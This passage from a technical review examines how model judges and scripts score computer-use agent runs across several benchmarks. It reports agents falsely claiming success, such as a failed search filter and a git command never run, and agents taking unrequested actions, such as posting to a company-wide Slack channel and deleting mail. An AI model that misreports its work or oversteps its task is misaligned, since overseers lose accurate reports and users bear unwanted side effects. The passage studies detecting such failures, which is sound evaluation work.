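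Large differences between agents are more likely to hold under a different judge than small ones, but Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge reversed the order of two agents that human evaluators had scored nine points apart. Many published differences are much smaller. The five highest scores on OSWorld-Pro range from 74.8% to 77.7%. With 305 tasks, each score has a sampling error of about five points either way, before counting any judge errors.

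On iOSWorld, four agents using only screenshots scored between 26.3% and 28.6%. In the human-labelled samples, the judge understated Opus's success rate by about 1.5 points and Gemini's by about six. The difference between these errors could easily reorder the four agents, but it could also be due to chance, since only 32 Gemini runs were labelled.

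## What screenshots do not show: judges compared with checks of machine state

Annotators who work from screenshots can make the same mistakes as a judge, for example when a document looks finished but the agent never saved it. A state checker reads the file itself, so comparing judges with state checkers can expose errors that the annotators miss, if the checker is right.

### How the screen and the machine come apart

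Unsaved edits are the simplest case. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent*, a user asked an agent to mirror a figure in the image editor GIMP. The agent flipped it, but the run ended with a save dialog still open. Although the image on screen was correct, the task's script failed the run because no saved copy existed. The open dialog was a visible clue. If the agent had never tried to save, the screen would have shown at most a small mark in the title bar.

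A setting may also be one menu deeper than the page in the last screenshot. Another user complained that Chrome always opened funbrain.com at launch. The first and last screenshots looked the same, and both showed Chrome's main settings page. A judge that saw only those two gave the run 0.1 out of 1. But Chrome's preference files did not contain the address, so the browser would no longer open it at launch.

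Li and colleagues found that their WindowsWorld judge wrongly accepted checkpoints when the list of actions suggested success but another window hid the actual state. One of their tasks is to format a file in a code editor and save it. If a second window then covers the editor, the action list still shows that the agent issued the format and save commands, but the screenshot doesn't show whether they worked.

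The same judge wrongly rejected checkpoints that the agent had met only briefly. Another WindowsWorld task requires the agent to open three project pages in Chrome before writing a summary in Word. The pages are out of sight once the agent switches to Word, so a judge that missed the frames showing them may score them as never opened.

Changes on a server are the hardest to check. In the Google Pixel example, the website might drop the comment without showing an error. Inspecting the agent's computer wouldn't help, because comments are stored in the site's database. Someone would have to query the database or reload the listing.

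Sometimes the screen does not show the machine's current state. In one run, an agent had to copy customer numbers into a new spreadsheet column and pad them with zeros to seven digits. It changed the file with a command, but the open spreadsheet window did not refresh. A judge that relied on the outdated screenshot scored the run zero, although the file held the correct values.

Missing evidence can therefore cause wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. GUI-RewardBench, the test set published with *Interactive Reward Agent* in July 2026, has 321 desktop runs labeled by each task's checking script. *Interactive Reward Agent* reports that judging 192 of the runs requires inspecting an output file, 89 depend on settings or other hidden state, and only 40 can typically be judged from the screen. The tasks were chosen to stress hidden evidence, so these shares don't show how common the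 problem is in ordinary use.

Screenshots still contain a lot of indirect evidence. A judge that was right on all 40 tasks whose outcomes were visible and guessed on the others would be right on about 56% of runs, but the best of four screenshot-based judges from earlier projects was right on 78.8%. It wrongly rejected 59 runs and wrongly accepted nine, so missing evidence does not necessarily make a judge lenient.

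### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A judge that reads the record better can correct an error only if the record contains the evidence. The judge behind two wrong verdicts in *Interactive Reward Agent* could inspect the machine as well as read screenshots, so these errors are not cases of hidden state.

In the first, a user wanted a video to fill the screen in the media player VLC. The agent switched to full-screen mode, but the final screenshot also showed a menu and playback controls over the picture. The judge concluded from these that VLC was still in a window and rejected the run. The task's script compared the size of VLC's window with the size of the screen and accepted the run. The judge could have made the same comparison but never queried the window's size.

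In the second case, a user wanted Chrome to warn about harmful websites. The judge opened the security page, saw that Standard protection was on, and accepted the run, but the script required Enhanced protection. The judge had read the setting correctly, and the disagreement was about what the request meant.

A judge may also miss evidence because its designer left it out of the input. Sun and colleagues gave their 27 judges only the last five screenshots of each run. One category of judge error covered mistakes the agent made in the middle of a run that left no trace in the final screens or its closing message. The people who made the reference labels replayed every screenshot, so the evidence for these mistakes was probably in the record. In another category, judges rejected successful runs because the final screen did not confirm success. More screenshots might resolve some of these cases,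 but only if an earlier one showed the result.

Human labels make it hard to count judge errors caused by evidence missing from the whole record. The WindowsWorld annotators worked from the same trajectories as the judge, so if a window covered the result in every screenshot, they could not see it either. The Youtu-Agent Team traced only one of its best judge's 53 errors to evidence that screenshots could not show, but that count is probably too low if its annotators also relied on screenshots.

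### Agreement on phones, websites and desktops

Sun and colleagues ran their judges on stored runs from three older benchmarks and used each benchmark's own human-written checking scripts as the reference. Agreement depended more on the platform than on the judge:

| Benchmark | Platform | Agreement of the best judges with the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Phone | close to 90% |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | within about 6 points of 90% |
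| OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop | well below 90% |

The order of platforms was the same for every judge. In a pilot study, even the best judges' verdicts differed from the scripts' results on roughly a quarter of desktop runs.

Phones are probably easier to judge because apps usually fill the screen and often save changes automatically. Phone runs are also shorter, at around a dozen steps, while desktop runs can reach a hundred. But differences in success rates complicate the comparison. Most of the AndroidWorld and OSWorld runs succeeded, which raises a lenient judge's agreement, while most of the WebArena runs failed, which lowers it.

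On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were runs that a judge accepted and the script rejected. They were concentrated in applications where the screen shows little about the outcome, which supports the explanation that judges miss state the screenshots don't show. They were also more common in runs longer than 16 steps, where accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the reported false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%.

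These numbers are consistent only if the false-positive rate is a share of all runs, so the share of failed runs that the judges accepted must have been higher. If at most half of the shorter runs failed, the judges accepted at least 40% of those failures.

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline on long runs to the five-screenshot limit, since a judge can't confirm everything a long task required from the last five frames. That is plausible, but long runs also fail more often, which gives a lenient judge more failures to mistake for successes.

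Script errors could account for some of the desktop disagreements. Epoch AI's review found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. If the scripts gave the wrong result on every run of those tasks, a judge that was right 90% of the time would agree with the scripts on about 82% of runs. Script errors at that rate could explain around half of the drop from 90% to 75%, and the rest would have to come from the judges or from harder tasks.

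### Five judges with one screenshot

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave five judges even less evidence, only the instruction and the final screenshot. Each judge returned a verdict and a probability that the agent had completed the task. The runs came from macOSWorld, Windows Agent Arena and OSWorld, and the labels came from the benchmarks' own success checks.

The table gives each judge's accuracy, followed by its Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

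| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91%, 0.058 | 71%, 0.091 | 77%, 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%, 0.063 | 75%, 0.099 | 79%, 0.081 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87%, 0.105 | 68%, 0.167 | 73%, 0.141 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85%, 0.097 | 69%, 0.142 | 72%, 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82%, 0.112 | 66%, 0.159 | 68%, 0.134 |

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current judges. They are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the share that succeeded. If the agents succeeded on 25% of the Windows tasks, a judge that marked every run as a failure would match Claude's 75%. The consistent gap between macOSWorld and the other two benchmarks is more informative, although it could reflect the mix of outcomes or the quality of the checks as well as what the screen shows.

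The Brier scores seem surprisingly good. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.091 on the Windows runs even though 29% of its verdicts were wrong. If it accepted a run whenever its stated probability was above 50%, each wrong verdict had a squared error of at least 0.25, so wrong verdicts account for at least 0.073 of the score. GPT-4o must then have been very sure of most of its correct verdicts and, on average, no more than about 56% sure of its wrong ones.

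A developer could then catch most errors by sending the uncertain verdicts to a person. But a judge cannot detect from a finished-looking edit that the agent never saved it, so it will probably sometimes give a wrong verdict with high confidence. Someone should repeat the measurement before relying on these scores to decide which verdicts need review.

Sumyk and Kosovan also measured how often the judges agreed with one another. GPT-4o and Claude had a kappa of 0.76 on macOSWorld, 0.71 on OSWorld and 0.66 on Windows Agent Arena. Agreement between other pairs was mostly lower. Sumyk and Kosovan link the disagreements to hidden state, since judges that can't see the outcome have to rely on their own assumptions.

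If each judge accepted about half of the OSWorld runs, a kappa of 0.71 means that GPT-4o and Claude gave the same verdict on about 85% of them. Given their accuracies, both must then have contradicted the benchmark's check on about 15% of runs, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent. The same calculation shows both judges contradicting the check on about 4% of runs for macOSWorld and 18% for Windows Agent Arena.

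Hidden state should often lead both judges to make the same mistake, because an unsaved document looks finished to both. A second model that sees the same screenshot would not catch that mistake. Both judges would also disagree with the check of machine state if the check were wrong.

### When the check is wrong

In the tests by Lù and colleagues, the web benchmarks' official rules had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts called successful. In one WebArena task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed, because the rule required the answer to match the park's name exactly.

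Many of these rules don't inspect stored state. For WebArena and VisualWebArena, they compare text, match the final web address, query images on the page or run small programs on its contents. A rule that reads a database or file is less likely to fail because of wording, but it can still reject a valid result that its author didn't anticipate.

The rules were no more accurate than the best judge in the study when both were compared with the experts' labels. At the collection's 27% success rate, the rules would wrongly reject about 120 of every 1,000 runs and wrongly accept about 30, while the GPT-4o judge would wrongly reject about 45 and wrongly accept just under 100. Both would therefore be right about 85% of the time.

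If the experts were scored against the rules, they would agree with them on about 85% of runs, and 80% of the disagreements would count as false positives. The experts' apparent precision would be 56%, so they would look like lenient judges even though they had made no mistakes. The 88% figure from OSWorld could arise partly in the same way, although OSWorld's scripts differ from these rules and may be less strict.

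Rules can also change which agent appears better. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules and the judge both reverse the experts' ranking of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. A researcher with only these two automatic methods might have taken their agreement as confirmation of the ranking. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, so each reversed lead is only two or three tasks.

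Some checks are too lax. In another case from *Interactive Reward Agent*, a user asked for the terminal to always open with the Solarized Dark theme. The judge inspected the settings, found a dark theme with a different palette, and rejected the run. The checking script accepted any permanent dark theme, so the paper counts the rejection as a judge error and calls the judge's reading too literal. But a user who asked for Solarized Dark by name could reasonably agree with the judge.

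The Chrome warning case is open to a similar objection. Standard protection also warns about websites that Google knows to be dangerous, so it arguably does what the user asked. A script applies the same interpretation every time, but that interpretation may still be wrong.

### What a disagreement can establish

The comparison is most convincing when the script checks exactly what the user requested. In the spreadsheet task, the user specified which numbers to copy and how many digits to use, and the file met both requirements. The screenshot-based judge was clearly wrong, and the outdated display explains why. In the Chrome and terminal cases, the disagreement between the judge and the script mostly reflects different standards for success.

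Scripts can also help compare judges on the same runs, even if some of the scripts' labels are wrong. The ranking is only partly protected from those errors, because a script that rejects valid results favours strict judges. For example, a judge that wrongly rejected the sentence about Acadia, as the script did, would be marked correct.

To find out why a judge and a script disagree, someone has to compare the instruction with the machine's final state and the evidence the judge received. Lù and colleagues came close to this by letting their annotators open the websites. Reviewing only the disagreements would save work. On OSWorld, reviewers would check about 250 of every 1,000 runs for one of the best judges. But they would miss any run on which the judge and the script made the same mistake, so they should also check a random sample of the runs on which the two agreed.

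## Experiments that change what the judge sees

Error rates measure how often a judge is wrong, but not which part of the trajectory caused its errors. To find out, researchers give a judge the same run twice and change one thing, such as the number of screenshots or whether the record includes the agent's reasoning. Any difference between the verdicts comes from that change or from randomness in the model.

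### Screenshots against text

Sun and colleagues varied the input to their judges in July 2026. The standard input was the last five screenshots plus the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

| Change to the input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots instead of five | under half a point | 5–7% |
| First screenshot and last two | under half a point | 5–7% |
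| No red marker showing where the agent clicked | no loss | 5–7% |
| No reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

They also varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16. Each judge's accuracy moved by two or three points, with no trend. This fits poorly with their claim that the five-screenshot limit caused the decline on long OSWorld runs. But more screenshots may still help on long runs without changing the overall average much, and even 16 screenshots cover only a small part of a 100-step run.

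Removing the agent's text hurt the judge's performance several times more on web tasks than on average. Sun and colleagues point out that the text the agent typed shows what it was trying to do, which the last few screenshots often don't show. Their judging rules probably add to the loss. When the user asks a question, the run succeeds only if the agent gives the answer in a final action, so a judge that can't read the actions has no answer to check.

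A smaller 2025 experiment by Lù and colleagues also found that most of the useful information came from the text. Their GPT-4o mini judge always read the agent's actions and reasoning. To show it the final page, they gave it a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the page's elements), both or neither.

| View of the final page | Precision | Success recall | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
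| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 82% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 81% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 81% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 80% |

A judge given no view of the page was only two or three percentage points less accurate than one given a screenshot. These accuracies are calculated for a 27% success rate, which is the rate across the whole collection of runs.

Lù and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts the judge, because precision was lower with both views than with the screenshot alone. That difference is small and could be due to chance. Their results on repeated actions are more convincing. With no view of the page, the judge found 59% of the runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop. With a screenshot it found only 18%, although the evidence for a loop is mostly in the action list, which the judge had in both cases.

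In BrowserArena, Anupam and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two agents a user had preferred. It matched 79% of the votes when it read only the text records, 68% when it also received animated recordings of the screen, and 48% with the recordings alone, when it also reported more confidence. But the test had only 25 comparisons, so the drop from 79% to 68% is about three votes. The text also included each agent's assessment of whether its last step had worked, which the voters could read too. A judge that trusted the agents too much might therefore have agreed with voters who made the same mistake.

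### Turning the screenshots into evidence first

Screenshots may have little effect because judges use them badly. Nam and colleagues tested a way to use them better in EVIDENT, where the judge must also catch answers that the agent never verified. In one case, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition, but it had reached only a list of search results on loosely related topics such as "Diabetes Burnout".

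Their judge works in three steps:

1. It lists what each screenshot shows, including text, prices, icons and selected options. At this stage it may not decide whether the task succeeded, and it may not count the agent's reasoning as evidence unless the same information appears on the screen.
2. It splits the agent's answer into claims, and matches these and the task's required checks to items on the list.
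3. It decides whether those items really support the claims and meet the requirements.

With the judge model and the runs held fixed, Nam and colleagues compared this input with three ways of supplying the images directly. The table shows agreement with human labels:

| Input | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Whole trajectory, downsampled | 72% | 64% | 68% |
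| Eight images at a time, plus previously recognised text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight images at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The gain is much larger than any effect of screenshots in OSReward. EVIDENT's judge depends more on the screen because it has to decide whether the agent saw particular facts, as well as whether the task succeeded. The result suggests that the images held useful information that the model failed to use when given them directly. It doesn't show which part of the method helped, since writing the evidence down also gave the model a more complete record than the downsampled images did.

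Extraction can also lose evidence. In one run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's list left out the relevant visual details. The later steps used only the list, so they could not recover those details.

### Do judges simply believe the agent?

Sun and colleagues use their text experiment to argue that most judges are lenient because they rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. They say this leads judges to accept failed runs that end with a confident claim of success. In one case that fits this explanation, the task required the agent to run the command `git status`, but neither the command nor its output appeared in the terminal. Several judges accepted the run based on the agent's own account.

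The experiment shows that verdicts depend on the text, but not that the text makes judges lenient. If the agent's reasoning mostly misled judges, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Since 11.6% of verdicts flipped, about 6.7% must have changed from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right. Removing all the text changed about 15% from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. The text probably misleads judges on some runs, but it helps them on more.

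Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the corrected verdicts were the false acceptances that the account predicts. A more direct test would change the agent's claims of success but not its actions or screenshots, and measure failure recall.

Lù and colleagues' error analysis includes some judge errors that follow an agent's false claim of success and others that don't. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. But a false claim of success can't explain the errors over the unbought cereal or the driving time, because the first agent said only that it had found the product and the second reported that the task was impossible.

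### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found that judges were lenient even when they could not read the agent's reasoning. The researchers call the tendency to accept flawed work agreement bias. The judges received every screenshot and action from about 1,300 runs on VisualWebArena and OSWorld. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 60% of the failed runs, and even GPT-5, the best judge tested, accepted 22%.

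The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, which then matched 98% of human labels on a separate set of runs. They don't describe similar repairs for OSWorld, so some of the apparent judge errors there may actually be script errors.

The agent's final answer probably remained in the input, since the agent gives it as part of its last action. Some judges may still have accepted a false answer. But many of the tasks required an action, such as buying a product, and for those tasks a sensible-looking series of clicks seems to have been enough for a judge to mark the task as successful.

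In one run, the user wanted to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. The ordinary judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching product and completed every necessary step. The agent had not compared prices, checked the packaging or bought anything.

#### Self-grounded verification

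Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model sees only the instruction and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it reads the whole trajectory alongside its own description and gives a verdict.

For the deodorant task, the description listed sorting by price, inspecting the packaging and checking out. The second call rated the run a partial success, which counts as a failure, because the agent had neither sorted the results nor inspected the packaging. It still did not mention that the agent had not paid, although the description listed checkout.

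The proposed explanation is that a model that has already read the trajectory tends to adjust its idea of the task to fit what the agent did. An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena supports this:

| Method | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 65% | 90% | 47% |
| Description and verdict in one call | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| Two calls, reusing the ordinary prompt | 74% | 85% | 67% |
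| Two calls, with a special first prompt | 76% | 84% | 71% |

Writing the description hardly helped when the model could already see the run, so nearly all the gain came from separating the calls. Rosset and colleagues found a similar effect with rubrics, which favoured the agent when one call both wrote the rubric and scored the run against it. Giving the ordinary judge a web search tool didn't help, so a lack of general knowledge was probably not the main problem. Andrade and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to please people at the expense of accuracy, but these experiments don't test that.

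The method improved accuracy for all 14 model configurations they tried, including these:

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 74% | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% → 80% | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% → 81% | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 81% → 86% | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

The ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *Let's Think in Two Steps* highlights gains of up to 25 points in failure recall and 14 in accuracy, which match the gains for GPT-4.1 Mini. The gain for GPT-5 was much smaller, and all these models are now old.

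The method also makes judges reject more successful runs. Some of these rejections are arguably fair. For example, an agent may buy the first result without comparing prices and happen to get the cheapest item. The script passes this run, but a judge with a list of expected steps may reject it because the agent never compared prices. This strictness could be useful for training, but it can also penalise a valid shortcut. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two-step method would lower overall accuracy if the agent succeeded on more than about 78% of its tasks, assuming the recalls stayed the same.

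A simpler change, letting the judge choose "partial success" as well as success or failure, also helped. With partial success counted as failure, the judge caught 47% of the failed VisualWebArena runs, up from 36%, with no loss of success recall. When it had only two options, the judge had apparently been labeling some runs as successes despite detecting faults in them.

### More reasoning

Letting a judge reason for longer usually makes it slightly more accurate. In Sun and colleagues' tests, turning on extended reasoning raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and that of Qwen3.5-397B by 0.9. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from its second-highest reasoning setting to its highest added 0.4 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting, just above the 90% standard that no judge reached in the main test.

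Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger judges gain less from reasoning. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the Qwen models went from no extended reasoning to some, while the Claude models went from a high reasoning setting to the next one up.

The gain was larger in Andrade and colleagues' experiments. Extended reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 65% to 70% on VisualWebArena and from 71% to 78% on OSWorld. The model still accepted 45% of the failed VisualWebArena runs. In several examples the judges wrote reasoning that supported the wrong verdict, which may be why more reasoning didn't remove the bias.

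### Asking the same judge again

Language models can choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical inputs at a moderate temperature of 0.7, 6–9% of the verdicts changed, but average accuracy stayed nearly the same.

A judge's accuracy can stay the same while many of its verdicts change, because the changes can cancel out. Suppose a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 runs. On a second reading, 40 of its right verdicts become wrong and 40 of its wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 90%, but 80 runs have new labels. Someone who only wants an agent's success rate over 1,000 runs can mostly ignore this. A training method uses each label separately, so it would reward some failed attempts and withhold reward from some successful ones depending on chance. At that rate, about 20 verdicts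 in a training update with 256 attempts would change if the judge read the runs again.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdicts more repeatable, but it doesn't make the doubtful ones more reliable. Replacing five screenshots with three still flips 5–7% of verdicts. In the earlier experiments, changing the screenshots had no larger effect than the judge's own randomness, removing the reasoning had a somewhat larger effect, and removing all the text had a far larger one.

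Taking a majority vote over repeated readings removes some of the randomness but leaves the bias. If a judge accepts a particular failed run on 70% of readings, a majority of nine readings will accept it about 90% of the time. Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each run eight times. The majority verdict was two points more accurate than a single reading on VisualWebArena and two points less accurate on OSWorld.

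Requiring more acceptances for a success verdict raised failure recall on the VisualWebArena test runs from 41% to 68% and accuracy from 65% to 72%, but lowered success recall from 92% to 77%. The threshold was chosen using 605 labelled runs. A single two-step verdict was more accurate, at 76%, and needed neither the labels nor the eight readings.

Asking the judge for a confidence score was less useful. Gemini scored 74% of the runs in the top tenth of the scale, although only 47% had succeeded, so no threshold could separate successes from failures well. The encouraging confidence scores in *CUAAudit* may therefore not hold for other judges.

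### Asking several judges

A majority vote of Sun and colleagues' three best judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. The vote would have been right on about 97% of runs if the judges' errors were independent, but the judges tend to fail on the same difficult runs. Using models from different companies makes little difference, since the average kappa between judges was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

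They also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but making use of this would require knowing which judge to believe. A high figure is also easy to reach on a yes-or-no question, because a judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would together include the right verdict every time. In their main results, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failures, so one or the other was right on at least 95% of runs.

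Disagreement among judges is more useful when runs can be discarded. To build the training set for their own judge, Sun and colleagues kept a trajectory only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the trajectories passed. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but it can't catch a failed run that every judge accepts, and a benchmark can't drop its hardest runs this way.

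## Tests made of failed work that looks finished

Two benchmarks from 2026 collect the kinds of failures that judges are most likely to accept. OSReward-Hard is a subset of OSReward runs, chosen mainly because human annotators disagreed about them. *AgentHorizon* pairs recordings of competent human work with instructions that the work does not satisfy. Unlike an unsaved file that no screenshot reveals, most of these failures are visible in the record, so a careful reader could catch them.

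### Runs that divided the annotators

To build OSReward-Hard, Sun and colleagues had senior reviewers re-examine 373 runs. They kept 284, and the published rates imply 86 successes and 198 failures. The other 89 stayed only in the main collection, some because the annotators' disagreement did not reflect real difficulty and others to keep a planned mix of platforms and outcomes. The three annotators had disagreed on most of the hard runs. But they had disagreed on only 282 runs in the whole collection, so all three must have agreed on at least 91 of the 373 candidates.

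The paper's examples of false successes have visible errors. One agent presented a documentary as recently popular, although the screen showed it was from 2017. Another found the right statistics page for Nvidia's shares but misread the beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. A third wrote a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero, which couldn't be right given the figures on the screen.

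The subset also includes successes that are hard to recognise because the agent reached the goal by a roundabout route.

### Why accuracy misleads on this subset

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 69.7%, or 198 of the 284 runs. A judge that rejected every run would also be right on 198. The two recalls show the difference between them:

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy |
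|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (strict) | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o (lenient) | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (very lenient) | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Rejecting every run | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.2 was 24 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but only because most of the runs were failures and GPT-5.2 rejected more runs. Their balanced accuracy was the same, barely above chance. Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate than GPT-5.2 but much better at telling successes from failures. With so few runs, Opus's balanced accuracy is uncertain by about six points either way, so its lead over Sonnet could be due to chance.

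The hard runs make up 28% of the full collection but account for about 82% of Opus's errors. Opus and GPT-4o were each right about 97% of the time on the other 735 runs, so nearly all of the nine-point gap between them on the full collection comes from the hard runs. This concentration of errors suggests that people and models find the same runs difficult, or that judges' errors influenced which runs were selected.

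Windows runs were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest. The Windows runs could last 100 steps on high-resolution screens, which may have made small details harder to find. Judges had the most trouble with perception errors, such as an agent misreading a number. Action errors, such as clicking the wrong place while following a sound plan, were the next hardest. Judges caught planning errors more often, probably because the agent's written reasoning reveals a bad plan.

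Training on false successes improved Sun and colleagues' own small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, less than its gain in failure recall suggests. Its final round of training used about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes that it had misjudged but could sometimes get right on repeated attempts. Over all its training, its failure recall on the hard subset rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but its success recall fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Balanced accuracy rose by only six points, so much of the change was the judge becoming stricter.

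### Swapping the instructions of two recordings

For *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues used 166 hours of screen recordings from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in a requirement that affected success, then carried out both tasks. Swapping the two instructions turns each recording into a failed attempt at the other task.

In the logo example, one instruction calls for a triangular accent, and its partner presumably calls for a pentagon. The pair gives four items:

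| | Recording with a triangle | Recording with a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction calls for a triangle | Success | Failure |
| Instruction calls for a pentagon | Failure | Success |

In the pentagon recording, the instruction asks for a triangle. The wrong shape is on the canvas by step 38 of 115, but the agent then recolours and exports it as instructed. A judge that checks only for the recolouring and export will find both. To catch the failure, it has to check whether the shape on the canvas is a triangle.

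Before review, every instruction and every recording appeared once in a success and once in a failure, so a judge couldn't tell success from failure using only one of them. Lù and colleagues checked this by having Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, judge the recordings without the instructions. It called 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched their assigned instruction, so the mismatched recordings look as complete as the matched ones.

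An earlier method is cheaper but lacks this protection. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made training examples by keeping a valid recording and having GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction that the recording did not satisfy. A judge trained on these examples might learn to recognise model-written instructions instead of comparing each instruction with its recording.

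The label review for *AgentHorizon* started with 850 matched items and 850 swapped ones. Reviewers dropped 327 of the matched items (38%) because they could not be sure that the recording satisfied its own instruction. They kept all the swapped items, which left 523 successes and 850 failures. The professionals who made the recordings spent an average of four hours on each one but often did not produce a clear success.

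The dropped recordings still appear among the failures, so some flawed recordings no longer have a matching success. A judge could exploit this, although Qwen did not in the test without instructions. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agreed on the labels.

They reserved 162 items for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models, working with tools, each judged every item eight times. An item went into the hard subset if no more than 18 of its 24 verdicts were right. The hard subset has 528 items and the easier one has 683.

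### Completed tasks with unwanted side effects

*AgentHorizon* divides failures into three types according to the damage:

- **Critical mistake:** the work misses the main objective, and the user must repeat it. The pentagon has this label.
- **Misunderstanding:** the work follows a plausible but wrong reading of the request, and a short correction is enough.
- **Bad side effect:** the work achieves the goal, but an unrequested action creates a cost, a risk or something to clean up.

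The boundaries are debatable. For example, someone who could quickly replace the pentagon might call it a misunderstanding.

In one side-effect case, an agent used the project-management site Trello and the messaging service Slack. It completed the requested workflow and updated the status, but the recording shows that it also posted an unrequested message to #all-staff, a channel for the whole organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

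A judge that looks for evidence of the requested work will find it in this recording. It will notice the wrong channel only if it also checks who received the message and whether the user wanted that. The Universal Verifier's separate side-effect pass is meant to catch such cases. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure but lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

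Judges rarely identified side effects correctly. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and named the right failure type in 24% of the side-effect cases, compared with 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings. Opus 4.7 did both in 12% of the side-effect cases. These figures understate how often the judges rejected side-effect runs, because a judge that rejects a run but names the wrong type gets no credit. GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of all failures in the hard subset, so it must have rejected many side-effect cases under another label.

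The difficulty split gives better evidence. About 52% of the side-effect cases were in the hard subset, compared with 48% of misunderstandings and 20% of critical mistakes.

OSReward can count a run as a success if the agent achieves the goal but also takes an unrequested action, and it records the fault in a separate alignment grade. In one example from its guidelines, an agent deletes mail the user only asked it to read. That agent would get the lowest alignment grade but could still pass, whereas *AgentHorizon* would count the deletion as a failure.

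### Results with and without tools

Lù and colleagues tested judges in two ways. A direct judge received the action log and a reduced screenshot for every step in one request. Some models needed four screenshots combined into one image to fit the input. A tool-using judge ran inside a coding agent, searched the files and chose which screenshots to open. These are results on the hard subset:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy with tools | Balanced accuracy without tools | Average screenshots opened with tools |
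|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 77.4% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | not tested | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% | 77.6% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 66.5% | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 64.6% | 69.5% | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8% | 60.1% | 1 |

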